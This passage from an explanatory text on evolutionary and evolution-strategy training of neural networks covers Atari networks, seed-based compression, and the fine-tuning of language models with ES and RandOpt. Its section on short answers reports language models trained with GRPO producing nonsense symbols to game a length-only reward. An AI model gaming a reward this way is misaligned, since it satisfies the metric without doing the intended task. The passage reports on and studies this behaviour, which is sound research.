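Such and colleagues, who worked at Uber AI Labs and included Stanley, wanted to know whether evolution could train networks without even estimating a gradient. They used a very simple genetic algorithm with a population of 1,000 networks. In each round, the best 20 become parents. The program makes each offspring by copying one parent, picked at random, and adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.002 to each weight. It never combines two parents. The best network also survives unchanged. Since the games start slightly differently each time, a high score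 can be luck, so the program plays 30 more games with each of the top ten before it picks the best.

The network has the same design as DQN's and, according to the paper, over four million weights. Training took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with seven to ten days for DQN. The table gives the scores for all 13 games tested. The scores in the random search column come from a program that only generated networks with random starting weights, tested them and kept the best.

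| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm, six times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 143 | 263 | 377 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 | 814 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 | 2,255 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,307 | 1,661 | 2,700 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 | 129,167 |
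| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 | 80 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 431 | 476 | 764 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 | 850 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 | −5,541 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 2,538 | 6,180 | 7,864 |

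Without the longer runs, the genetic algorithm, DQN and ES each have the best score on three games, and A3C has the best on four. Compared with each of the other three in turn, the genetic algorithm scores higher on six of the 13 games. These comparisons are rough because DQN trained on a fifth as many frames, the A3C scores come from games with different starting positions, and the genetic algorithm's results are medians of only five runs. Such and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, but it does show that selection can train a network of this size.

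Random search beat DQN on Frostbite, Skiing and Venture, and A3C on six games. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo block by block, and gets a large reward for entering the finished igloo. One random network jumped down four rows and back up three times, built the igloo, went straight in, and repeated the sequence on the next level. It scored 3,620, and its median over 200 other starts was 3,170, so it had not just found a lucky sequence of moves for one particular start. The program had picked this network from a large number of random ones without adjusting any of its weights.

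Such and colleagues conclude that some Atari games are easier than they had seemed from the low scores of leading methods. The genetic algorithm still beat random search on all 13 games, on nine of them by a statistically significant margin, so repeated mutation and selection improved on what random search could find.

The genetic algorithm did much worse on the walking humanoid. Although this network had only about 167,000 weights, the algorithm needed about 1,500 rounds to pass the score that counts as solving the task, while evolution strategies needed about 100. Felipe Such and colleagues could not explain the difference.

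In a maze, however, evolution strategies did worse than the genetic algorithm. The reward rose as a small robot's straight-line distance to the goal shrank, so the robot could score well by driving into a dead end near the goal. The genetic algorithm got stuck there. In eight out of ten runs, evolution strategies did not get that far, because they could not reliably get the robot through a narrow corridor. According to the paper, they failed because they improve the average score of the perturbed copies. If most copies crash in the corridor, the average falls, even if a few get through and score higher. A genetic algorithm would keep those few. A version of the genetic algorithm that ignored the reward and selected robots for ending up in new places did reach the goal.

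### A network stored as a list of seeds

A population of 1,000 networks with four million weights each takes up a lot of memory, so Such and colleagues stored random seeds instead of the weights. Every network in the population descends from one random network through a series of random mutations, and a seed is enough to reproduce each mutation. The program can therefore rebuild a network by starting from the original one and reapplying the mutations in order.

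1. Generate the ancestor's four million weights from the starting seed.
2. Generate four million random numbers from the first mutation seed, multiply them by 0.002 and add them to the weights.
3. Repeat this with the second mutation seed, then the third, and so on to the end of the list.

In symbols, if θₙ stands for the weights after n mutations and τₙ for the nth seed,

θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + σ × ε(τₙ).

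Anyone with the list of seeds, the wiring, the mutation size and the same random number generator can rebuild exactly the same weights, so the rebuilt network makes the same move on every screen. Each seed takes 28 bits, so after 300 mutations the list has 301 seeds and takes up about 1,050 bytes. Four million weights at four bytes each take up 16 million bytes, about 15,000 times as much. Such and colleagues report that the lists for their final Atari networks were between 8,000 and 50,000 times smaller than the weights.

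The method cannot compress a network trained in another way, because there is no reason a short list of seeds should produce it. It works here because every weight is built from the generator's numbers, and the game scores only determine which seeds stay on the list. Choosing one network out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and according to the paper, the seeds could be about that short. Over 300 rounds, the scores can therefore have contributed at most about 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes, to a network of four million weights.

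The full list of 301 numbers would fit on a printed page, but reading it would not show how the network plays. A seed such as 81,204,117 is only a starting point for the generator and does not stand for "jump" or "avoid the bear"; 81,204,118 would give a different set of changes. Each seed changes all four million weights, so no entry on the list belongs to a particular part of the network. Someone could rebuild the network before and after each mutation and watch it play to find out when it began to enter the igloo. The mutation responsible would still be four million small changes, with no labels to explain what each one does.

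Here a complete and exact description of the network fits on one page, but a reader still can't tell from it what the network does. The number of weights is therefore not the only thing that makes a network hard to read.

### Rugged landscapes

Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, compared a genetic algorithm with evolution strategies on tasks that change during training. The genetic algorithm learned the current task best in ten of 18 settings, but it forgot earlier tasks more than evolution strategies did in all 18. Evolution strategies had the best balance between learning and remembering in eight settings. The paper attributes these results to how the methods use their copies of the network. A genetic algorithm keeps a scattered population, so when the task changes, a distant member may already do well and take over. Evolution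 strategies average the copies into one network, which tends to settle where small changes to the weights do little harm.

To study the difference more closely, they built an artificial landscape in which two tasks alternate every 100 rounds. Each task has three peaks of its own, and both share a slightly higher peak in the middle. A ripple covers the landscape, so valleys surround every point of a regular grid. They tested whether the centre of the population would end up on the shared peak.

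The genetic algorithm does better than evolution strategies when there are only two coordinates. It reaches the shared peak however deep the ripple is, because it keeps any copy that lands on higher ground across a valley, even if such jumps are rare. Evolution strategies with the same perturbation size (σ = 0.2) get stuck when the ripple is deeper than 0.8. Raising σ to 0.4 lets them cross the deepest valleys tested, but at σ = 0.8 they usually fail to stay on the peak.

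The order reverses when more coordinates matter. Nisioti and colleagues gave the landscape 128 coordinates and let the ripple affect some of them, while the rest did not affect the score. Both methods used σ = 0.4. The table shows how many of 24 runs ended on the shared peak.

| Method | Ripple depth | 2 rippled coordinates | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
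| Genetic algorithm | 0.8 | 24 | 24 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1.6 | 24 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ES | 0.4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| ES | 0.8 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| ES | 1.6 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

A random perturbation moves every coordinate, and each rippled coordinate that moves off its grid point lowers the score. Suppose each one lowers it by 0.1 on average. With two rippled coordinates, a copy's score falls by about 0.2, and a lucky copy can make up for this by getting closer to the shared peak. With 64 rippled coordinates, the score falls by about 6.4, but the highest peak is only 0.7 high. Even the best copy is then worse than its parent, so the genetic algorithm stays where it is, and a larger population helps little.

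Evolution strategies don't need any copy to beat the parent. All the copies lose roughly the same amount, so the loss hardly affects their ranking, and those that moved towards the peak still tend to rank higher. The losses are not exactly equal, though, and with a deep ripple on many coordinates, the differences between them probably outweigh the gains from moving towards the peak, which would explain the zeros in the last row.

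All the runs in the table had 128 coordinates, and both methods always succeeded when two of them were rippled. Success depends on how many coordinates affect the score, much as the slowdown of hill climbing depends on the effective rank and not on the number of weights. This could explain why a simple genetic algorithm succeeded with four million weights on Atari but struggled with a much smaller network on the humanoid. Nisioti and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot on which their genetic algorithm lost its advantage. When they mutated their trained networks, only the HalfCheetah offspring did clearly worse than exact copies of the parent. However, they have not shown that many coordinates affect the score on HalfCheetah.

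## Fine-tuning a language model with 30 random copies

The evolved Atari networks had about four million weights, and even a small language model has over a hundred times as many. Most earlier attempts to evolve language models therefore changed only a small part of the model. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists one experiment that evolved 325 weights in a model's last layer and another that evolved up to 1,600 weights in an add-on. A genetic algorithm that changed about 9.5 million weights did worse than Adam.

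Qiu's team, which includes Risto Miikkulainen, who co-invented NEAT, instead changed every weight in models with up to 14 billion weights. The team used about 30 copies per round and reports that earlier work used 10,000 or more for much smaller networks. It says this is the first time evolution strategies (ES) have successfully fine-tuned all the weights of a model this large, but that depends on what counts as an evolution strategy. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues had already fine-tuned language models with MeZO, which perturbs all the weights in a single random direction at each step and needs only two scores per step. According to Qiu and colleagues, MeZO saved a lot of memory but performed no better than other methods.

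### One round, line by line

The parent is a pretrained language model. In the main experiments, each round goes as follows.

1. Draw 30 random seeds, one for each copy.
2. For each seed, generate a random number from the standard bell curve for every weight, multiply it by σ = 0.001 and add it to the weight.
3. Let the perturbed model answer all the training questions. Its average reward is the copy's score.
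4. Generate the same numbers again from the seed and subtract them, which restores the parent.
5. When all 30 copies have scores, standardise them: subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation.
6. Generate all 30 perturbations once more and move the parent by their weighted average.

The last step follows the formula from the Atari experiments, with standardised scores Zᵢ in place of raw ones and no division by σ:

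new weights = old weights + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀) / 30,

with α = 0.0005. Suppose the scores average 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A copy that scores 0.60 gets a weight of +2, so the parent moves towards it. A copy that scores 0.54 gets −1, so the parent moves in the opposite direction from its perturbation.

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it calculates, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. In step 3, it always picks the most probable token, so all differences between the scores come from the weights. Steps 2 and 4 work on one layer at a time, so the program needs little more memory than running the model does. Qiu and colleagues left out Adam, as well as the opposite pairs and the ranking that Salimans and colleagues used, to see what the basic method could do.

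As with the evolved Atari networks, a list of seeds can record all the changes, though here the list also includes the scores. After 500 rounds, it contains 15,000 seeds and 15,000 standardised scores. At four bytes per number, the list takes up 120,000 bytes, while the model's seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 14 billion bytes.

### Countdown puzzles

The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target using basic arithmetic. In one puzzle, the target was 17 and the numbers were 49, 41 and 73. After 400 rounds, a model with three billion weights correctly answered 49 − (73 − 41) and received the full reward. In its written reasoning, the model first tried 49 + 41 − 73, which also equals 17, but it miscalculated 49 + 41 as 80, got 7 and tried another combination. This mistake did not lower the reward, which covered only the final answer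 and its format.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two kinds of reinforcement learning (RL), GRPO and PPO. In GRPO, a policy gradient method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and the program standardises their rewards within the group. GRPO compares answers from one model, whereas ES compares models with different weights. Dr. GRPO is a variant with some of the normalisation removed. PPO, an older method, usually trains a second network to predict the reward.

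The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. "B" stands for billions of weights. Qwen models come from Alibaba and Llama models from Meta. The table includes two software versions of GRPO, GRPO-Zero and VERL. For GRPO-Zero, it shows the better of the results with groups of 8 and 30 answers.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO (GRPO-Zero) | GRPO (VERL) | Dr. GRPO (VERL) | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
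| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

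ES has the highest score for every model. All the methods generated the same number of answers, about three million per run, and ES needed no backward passes. It also used the same settings throughout, while the PPO and GRPO-Zero runs used the best of four settings for each model.

The 2026 revision of the paper adds the VERL columns, which weaken its claim that RL failed on some models while ES worked on all of them. The smallest Qwen model learned almost nothing with GRPO-Zero but reached 13% with VERL, which uses the same method, so the failure was due to the implementation or its settings. The lead of ES on this model shrank from about 14 points to 0.9, a difference that chance alone can explain with 2,000 test puzzles. The leads of 9 to 17 points on the three models with the highest ES scores are much too large to be due to chance, but the VERL runs used default settings, so tuning might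 reduce them.

ES had no clear lead over RL in mathematics, where researchers have spent more effort on tuning RL. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7B model with ES on a standard collection of problems and compared three saved versions of it with three published RL models on five tests. The untrained model averaged 26.5%, the ES versions between 45.6% and 48.3%, and the RL models between 40.8% and 49.6%. Qiu and colleagues chose the ES versions partly by their results on these same tests, which favours ES somewhat.

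These figures count one attempt per problem. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) instead count the problems a model solves at least once in several attempts, and both report an advantage for ES. ES and GRPO can also be applied one after the other. In two of the small models that Ba and colleagues trained, the average success rate was almost the same whichever came first.

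### Short answers and nonsense symbols

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the people who designed it did not intend. Qiu and colleagues claim that ES is less prone to it than RL. Their evidence comes from training a 7B Qwen model to give shorter answers. For each question they wrote down the shortest correct answer, and the reward was

reward = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

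The correct answer to "Solve: 3 + 5 =" is "8", which is one character long. The formula compares only lengths, so a model that outputs a question mark gets the same reward as one that outputs "8".

RL programs often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β that the experimenter chooses. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the tuned model's token probabilities differ from the original ones. With a β of 0 or 0.01, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with ES never did, although ES used no penalty. The table shows averages over four runs of 1,000 rounds, with rewards rescaled so that 1 is perfect. It leaves out the models that hacked the reward.

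| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 | sometimes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 | none |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 | none |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 | none |

ES earned about the same reward as GRPO while staying closer to the original model, and its results varied less from run to run. The paper's figure for the difference in variation, a factor of 15.5, compares the most variable GRPO setting with the steadiest ES setting. For the closest pair, the factor is about five.

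Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO picks tokens at random, so it may pick a nonsense symbol that happens to raise the reward, and training then makes that symbol more probable. ES improves the average score of many randomly perturbed copies of the model, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights adds little to that average. The second explanation doesn't rule out tricks that still work after small changes to the weights. Giving a one-character answer to everything could well be such a trick, and the reward would not penalize it.

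The evidence is also narrow. The training set had two questions and the test set had eight, all easy, such as the capital of France. A slightly stronger penalty stopped the nonsense under GRPO. Qiu and colleagues still suggest that models tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails, but they did not test this.

### Thirty worse copies and a better parent

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ES works because some of the 30 copies happen to be better than the parent, by scoring the parent along with its copies in every round. The model was a Qwen 2.5 with seven billion weights, trained on Countdown and four-by-four Sudokus with the settings described above. All the copies answered the same 800 problems in every round, so luck with the questions could not affect the comparison.

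At first, a fair number of copies did better than the parent. Partway through the 500 rounds, that number fell to zero or nearly zero and stayed there, but the parent kept improving. Dailey and colleagues found the same pattern with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with an image classifier with only 60,000 weights, which started out random.

This can happen with the bowl-shaped loss x² + 3y². Suppose the parent is near the bottom, at (0.05, 0.05), where the loss is 0.01. Four copies each change both x and y by 0.2.

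| Change in x | Change in y | Loss | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.25 | −1.26 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.09 | +1.26 |
| +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.13 | +0.63 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.21 | −0.63 |

Even the best copy has nine times the parent's loss, because all four landed higher up the bowl, either across the bottom on the opposite side or further up the parent's side. The upward curvature adds 0.16 to the loss of every copy. The slope at the parent's position then adds or subtracts 0.08 or 0.04, depending on the direction. Standardising removes the shared 0.16 and leaves only the effect of the slope.

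With σ = 0.2, each ε is +1 or −1. The weighted average is −0.32 for x and −0.95 for y, which is exactly the direction of steepest descent. A step with α = 0.04 moves the parent to (0.037, 0.012), where the loss is about 0.002. This step removes four fifths of the parent's loss, even though all four copies were much worse than the parent. A genetic algorithm that replaces the parent only when a copy has a lower loss would have left it unchanged.

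In the language model, the same thing happens with seven billion weights, and Dailey and colleagues traced it to three mechanisms.

Curvature makes the copies worse than their parent. Dailey and colleagues took saved versions of the model from different stages of training and perturbed each in 300 random directions, varying the size of the perturbations. Around the untrained model, larger perturbations made the scores more varied but hardly changed the average. After 100 rounds of training they lowered the average, and after 500 rounds they lowered it further. By then, copies made with the usual σ of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the parent on Sudoku.

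The second mechanism is that the ranking of the copies remains informative. Directions that scored relatively well with a large perturbation usually also did so with a small one, even where every large perturbation was worse than the parent. One reason is that random perturbations of seven billion weights are almost equal in length, typically differing by less than one part in 100,000. If the reward curves downwards equally in all directions, every copy therefore loses almost the same amount, as in the toy example. If it curves more in some directions than others, the losses differ slightly, which adds noise to the scores.

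The third is averaging, which keeps the useful part of the perturbations and cancels much of the rest.

### Why not use smaller perturbations?

With a σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies beat the parent, but training made much less progress because a language model's score does not change smoothly with its weights. A tiny change in the weights can turn one token into another and make a right answer wrong. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model's weights along a straight line, its accuracy fluctuated over distances far shorter than the usual perturbation. These fluctuations hide the effect of the slope when perturbations are small, and uneven curvature hides it when they are very large.

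Dailey and colleagues model the jitter as random noise with standard deviation s and give the best size in between as

σ = (2s² / sum of the squared curvatures)^(1/4).

At this size, the average copy will usually be worse than the parent by several times the spread of the scores. If little of the spread comes from the slope, the gap is about √r/2 standard deviations, where r counts the directions that curve appreciably, similar to the effective rank in the sine-curve experiments. The best of 30 random scores is typically about two standard deviations above their average. On these assumptions, with about 17 equally curved directions, even the best copy would be no better than the parent. This figure is only a rough guide because the formula treats the landscape as a simple bowl, but it explains why a well-chosen σ tends to produce copies worse than the parent.

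### Fifteen thousand steps sideways

In a model with N copies and d weights, the average useful movement per round is at most α, while the sideways movement is about α√(d/N). The ratio between them is

√(7,000,000,000 / 30) ≈ 15,000.

For every unit the parent moves in the direction that improves the score fastest, it moves 15,000 units in directions that don't improve it. The angle between the update and the fastest-improving direction is about 89.996 degrees. The true ratio is higher, because 15,000 is calculated with the useful movement at its maximum, and jitter and uneven curvature reduce that movement.

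The update still helps because it moves the weights only a short distance. A perturbed copy lies about 84 units from the parent (0.001 × √7,000,000,000), while an update moves the parent only about 7.6 units. The drop in performance from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times smaller for the update than for a perturbed copy. If curvature makes the average copy solve 6% fewer problems than the parent, it makes the updated model solve only 0.05% fewer, and a small gain along the slope is enough to outweigh that.

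More copies shorten the sideways part of the update but don't change the average useful part. Adding copies therefore helps little once curvature barely reduces the improvement. Dailey and colleagues tested this by calculating many separate updates from the same saved model, using different numbers of copies. The average improvement rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 30, while the updates kept getting shorter. This is the best explanation so far of how 30 copies can be enough for billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues had only suggested that fine-tuning might depend on relatively few directions.

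Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best copy. In each round they took the perturbation with the highest score, shortened it to the length of a normal update and applied it to the parent. The language model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. The simplest version of their mathematical model predicts this. The best of 30 perturbations typically has a useful part of about 2σ, which shortening reduces to about 0.00019. With a step of the same length, the weighted average moves up to 0.0005 in the useful direction, about 2.7 times as far.

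### Does this still count as selection?

A genetic algorithm that keeps its parent until a copy beats it would soon stop making progress in these experiments. The method Qiu and colleagues use keeps none of the copies. It combines their changes to form the next model and reverses the changes from copies that scored below average, a step that has no equivalent in selective breeding.

The method still uses selection in a looser sense, because the program compares the results of random changes and gives the better ones more influence on the next version. It can be described equally well as estimating the gradient. The average update in Dailey and colleagues' model points along the gradient, as Whitelam's average did for a genetic algorithm with small perturbations.

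Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm of optimisation, different from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods. Their experiments rule out the idea that evolution strategies need better offspring to move towards, but the rest of their explanation is less novel. They acknowledge that earlier work on perturbation methods had described the trade-off between noise and curvature. Nisioti and colleagues had also already shown, on a rippled landscape, that evolution strategies can climb where nearly all random copies lose height.

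### What the sideways movement leaves behind

Over a whole run, the sideways steps add up like a random walk. After T rounds, the typical change in each weight is α√(T/30), which is 0.002 after 500 rounds, or twice the size of the perturbations. The total distance is about 171 units, of which movement in the useful direction can contribute at most 0.25, even if that direction never changed. Dailey and colleagues report that the total changes measured in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, an April 2026 comparison of ES with GRPO by Hoy, Wang and Pan, were within a few percent of this prediction.

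Qiu and colleagues had noticed the same thing in their own models. Countdown training raised accuracy by as much as 53 points, but the changes in the weights looked almost exactly like a random walk. Someone who subtracted the old weights from the new ones to find out what the model had learned would see almost nothing but noise. In the 7B model trained to give short answers, however, small changes were more common than in a random walk.

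In January 2026, researchers reported that ES made larger and denser changes than GRPO, a gradient-based method that does not add random numbers to every weight. They also reported that models tuned with ES forgot more of their earlier skills. The work by Hoy, Wang and Pan qualifies the first finding. The predicted distance the weights move depends only on α, the number of rounds, the number of copies and the number of weights. The rewards do not affect it, because standardising always gives the scores the same spread. Random scores would move the weights just as far. The size of the change is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has learned or how differently it behaves.

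The random movement of the weights can still contribute to forgetting. Later updates can repair damage to the skill being trained, because that damage lowers the scores, but damage to a skill that no question tests leaves the scores unchanged and goes uncorrected. This would explain how a model can improve at Countdown while getting worse at something else, though none of the experiments here isolates the effect. Gradient-based training can also cause forgetting, but without this steady random drift.

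The experiment with short answers seems to point the other way, since ES changed the model's token probabilities less than GRPO did. Qiu and colleagues take a low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities. But they measured it on answers to eight simple questions, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can still write a program or translate a letter. Four members of the team have since worked with Kajetan Schweighofer on a paper about overcoming forgetting under ES, so they evidently regard forgetting as a problem.

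### Cheaper copies, and training from scratch

Perturbing all the weights separately is slow when there are many copies, because a processor cannot share much work between them. Qiu and colleagues therefore use few copies and have each one answer many questions. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that reduces the computation each copy needs.

A layer's weights form a table. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and an ordinary perturbation needs a random number for each entry. In its simplest form, EGGROLL draws only one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and changes each entry by the product of its row's number and its column's number. The perturbed layer's output is then the original layer's output plus a small correction that takes little computation. Many copies can share the large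 table, and each needs only its own two short lists of random numbers. A single perturbation is very restricted, but the average of many can change the table in far more varied ways.

This makes much larger populations practical. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* used them to pretrain a small language model from random weights, without backpropagation. The model calculated only with whole numbers, which is awkward for gradient descent because rounding makes the loss change in jumps instead of smoothly. Small populations work for fine-tuning, but the paper concludes that pretraining needs large ones. It describes methods such as MeZO, which use two scores per step, as unsuitable for pretraining.

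Leading models are still trained very differently. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* describes backpropagation as the usual method for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and Qiu and colleagues call RL the dominant method of fine-tuning. They tuned models with at most 14 billion weights, on puzzles and mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Backpropagation had already trained the model to read the question, write English and do some arithmetic before the 30 copies first tried Countdown, and random changes made only the last adjustments to its weights.

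## One round of random guesses around a pretrained model

Qiu's team needed hundreds of rounds of random changes to fine-tune a language model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried to do it in one round. Their method, RandOpt, has four steps.

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and add a random number to every weight of each, with a σ of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score every copy on the same 200 questions.
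3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and take their most common answer.

Unlike ES, RandOpt never moves the parent. It ends with 50 separate models, so answering a question takes 50 times as much computation as with one.

The table shows the percentage of Countdown puzzles each method solved after about the same amount of training computation. The last column, in which the best copy answers alone, comes from *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026).

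| Model | Before | Before, 50 votes | PPO | GRPO | ES | ES, 50 votes | RandOpt, 50 votes | RandOpt, best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 6.7 | 30.8 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 10.0 | 12.8 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 | 10.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 64.8 | 66.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 75.6 | 85.0 | 74.4 |
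| Llama 3.1, 8B | 10.8 | 25.6 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 10.7 |

RandOpt does better on this task than PPO, GRPO and single-answer ES on every model except the smallest. But it votes over 50 answers per question while the other methods give one, and most of its gain disappears without the vote. The RL runs also look weak. GRPO did not improve Llama 3.1 8B here, whereas Qiu and colleagues reached 47 to 51% with two versions of GRPO on the same model and task. Results on the six other tasks are more mixed. For instance, GRPO reached 51.0% and RandOpt 43.0% when OLMo 3 7B classified chemical reactions.

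### How many random changes help?

Gan and Isola explain the result by the number of improved copies near a large pretrained model. They define the solution density as the probability that a random change raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m.

Here θ is the pretrained weights, ε is the random change and s is the score. If δ is 0.1 for a margin of five points, one in ten randomly changed copies scores at least five points higher than the pretrained model.

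In Qwen 2.5 models tested with a σ of 0.005, the density rose with model size at every reported margin. At a margin of zero, the share of copies that matched or beat the parent rose from 0% in the 0.5B model to 64% in the 32B model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

As with the networks that learned sine curves, about half of all random changes help if they are small enough. Part of the rise at a margin of zero could therefore occur only because a σ of 0.005 does less damage in a larger model. This would not explain why copies that gain five points also become more common.

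The copies that gained most on one task tended to do worse on others. Gan and Isola tested 500 copies on seven tasks and ranked them on each. They measured diversity as one minus the average correlation between the rankings, so it is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. Diversity rose with model size, and they conclude that the copies are specialists. However, chance differences in the scores would also make the rankings unrelated, so a high value alone does not show whether a copy is a specialist or was lucky on one test.

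### Continuing a curve

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much smaller network, which predicts the next value of a curve from the last few values. The network can continue the curve to any length by taking its own predictions as input. They made 1,000 copies of the network, each with random changes to its weights, and had each copy continue a straight line. How the copies continued the line depended on the network's pretraining.

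Without any pretraining, small changes to the weights hardly affected the predictions. Larger changes did, but none of the copies continued the line well.

A second network had trained on a mixture of sine waves, straight lines, square waves, sawtooth waves and other shapes. It could not reliably tell from a few values which kind of curve to continue. Its randomly changed copies continued the line in many different ways that resembled the shapes from pretraining, and the best few copies followed the line more closely than the original network did.

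A third network had trained only on straight lines. It already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes had nothing to improve.

In the second case, the changes seem to have altered which of the familiar shapes the network produced, and selection kept the copies that produced lines. RandOpt also depends on pretraining in language models. When it started from random weights, it solved almost no Countdown puzzles, whatever the size of the model. It also did not improve a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights. Gan and Isola leave open whether varied training data also produces the effect in language models.

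### The same gain with every weight left alone

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) ran Gan and Isola's code and confirmed the gains. They then tried to find which part of the method produces them.

A language model is a stack of similar blocks, each made up of several tables of weights. Dufour and colleagues perturbed one block of OLMo 3 7B at a time, and perturbing any single block gave much of the gain on Countdown. Perturbing just one component of the first block gave at least 85% of the gain.

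Dufour and colleagues next left all the weights unchanged and altered the model's token scores instead. A language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one. They drew a random number for each token and added it to that token's score. Each "copy" is the same model with a different list of these numbers, which it uses at every step and for every question. Suppose the model gives "add" a score of 5.0 and "subtract" 4.6, and one copy's list has −0.3 for "add" and +0.4 for "subtract". The totals are 4.7 and 5.0, so this copy continues with "subtract", as it will whenever "add" leads by less than 0.7. When the lead in the original model is large enough, the list doesn't change which token is picked. Selection and voting work as before.

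They also tried voting alone, without creating or selecting among copies of the model. The unchanged model answered each question 50 times, picking tokens at random, and the most common answer counted.

The table gives results for OLMo 3 7B on Countdown and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The original setting uses Gan and Isola's code, with 5,000 copies and answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The second setting allows 2,048 tokens on MATH-500 and uses 1,000 copies, except for the weight changes on Countdown, which use 2,000. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

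| Task and setting | Unchanged model | Random weight changes | Random output bias | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, original | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Countdown, second | 66.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| MATH-500, original | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| MATH-500, second | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |

The bias does about as well as the weight changes on Countdown and somewhat better on MATH-500. The largest gap, in the last row, depends on the number of copies. With 5,000 copies instead of 1,000, the weight changes reach 80.7%. In the original setting, Dufour and colleagues compared the two methods on 28 combinations of model and task. They found no statistically reliable difference on 22, and each method did better on three of the other six.

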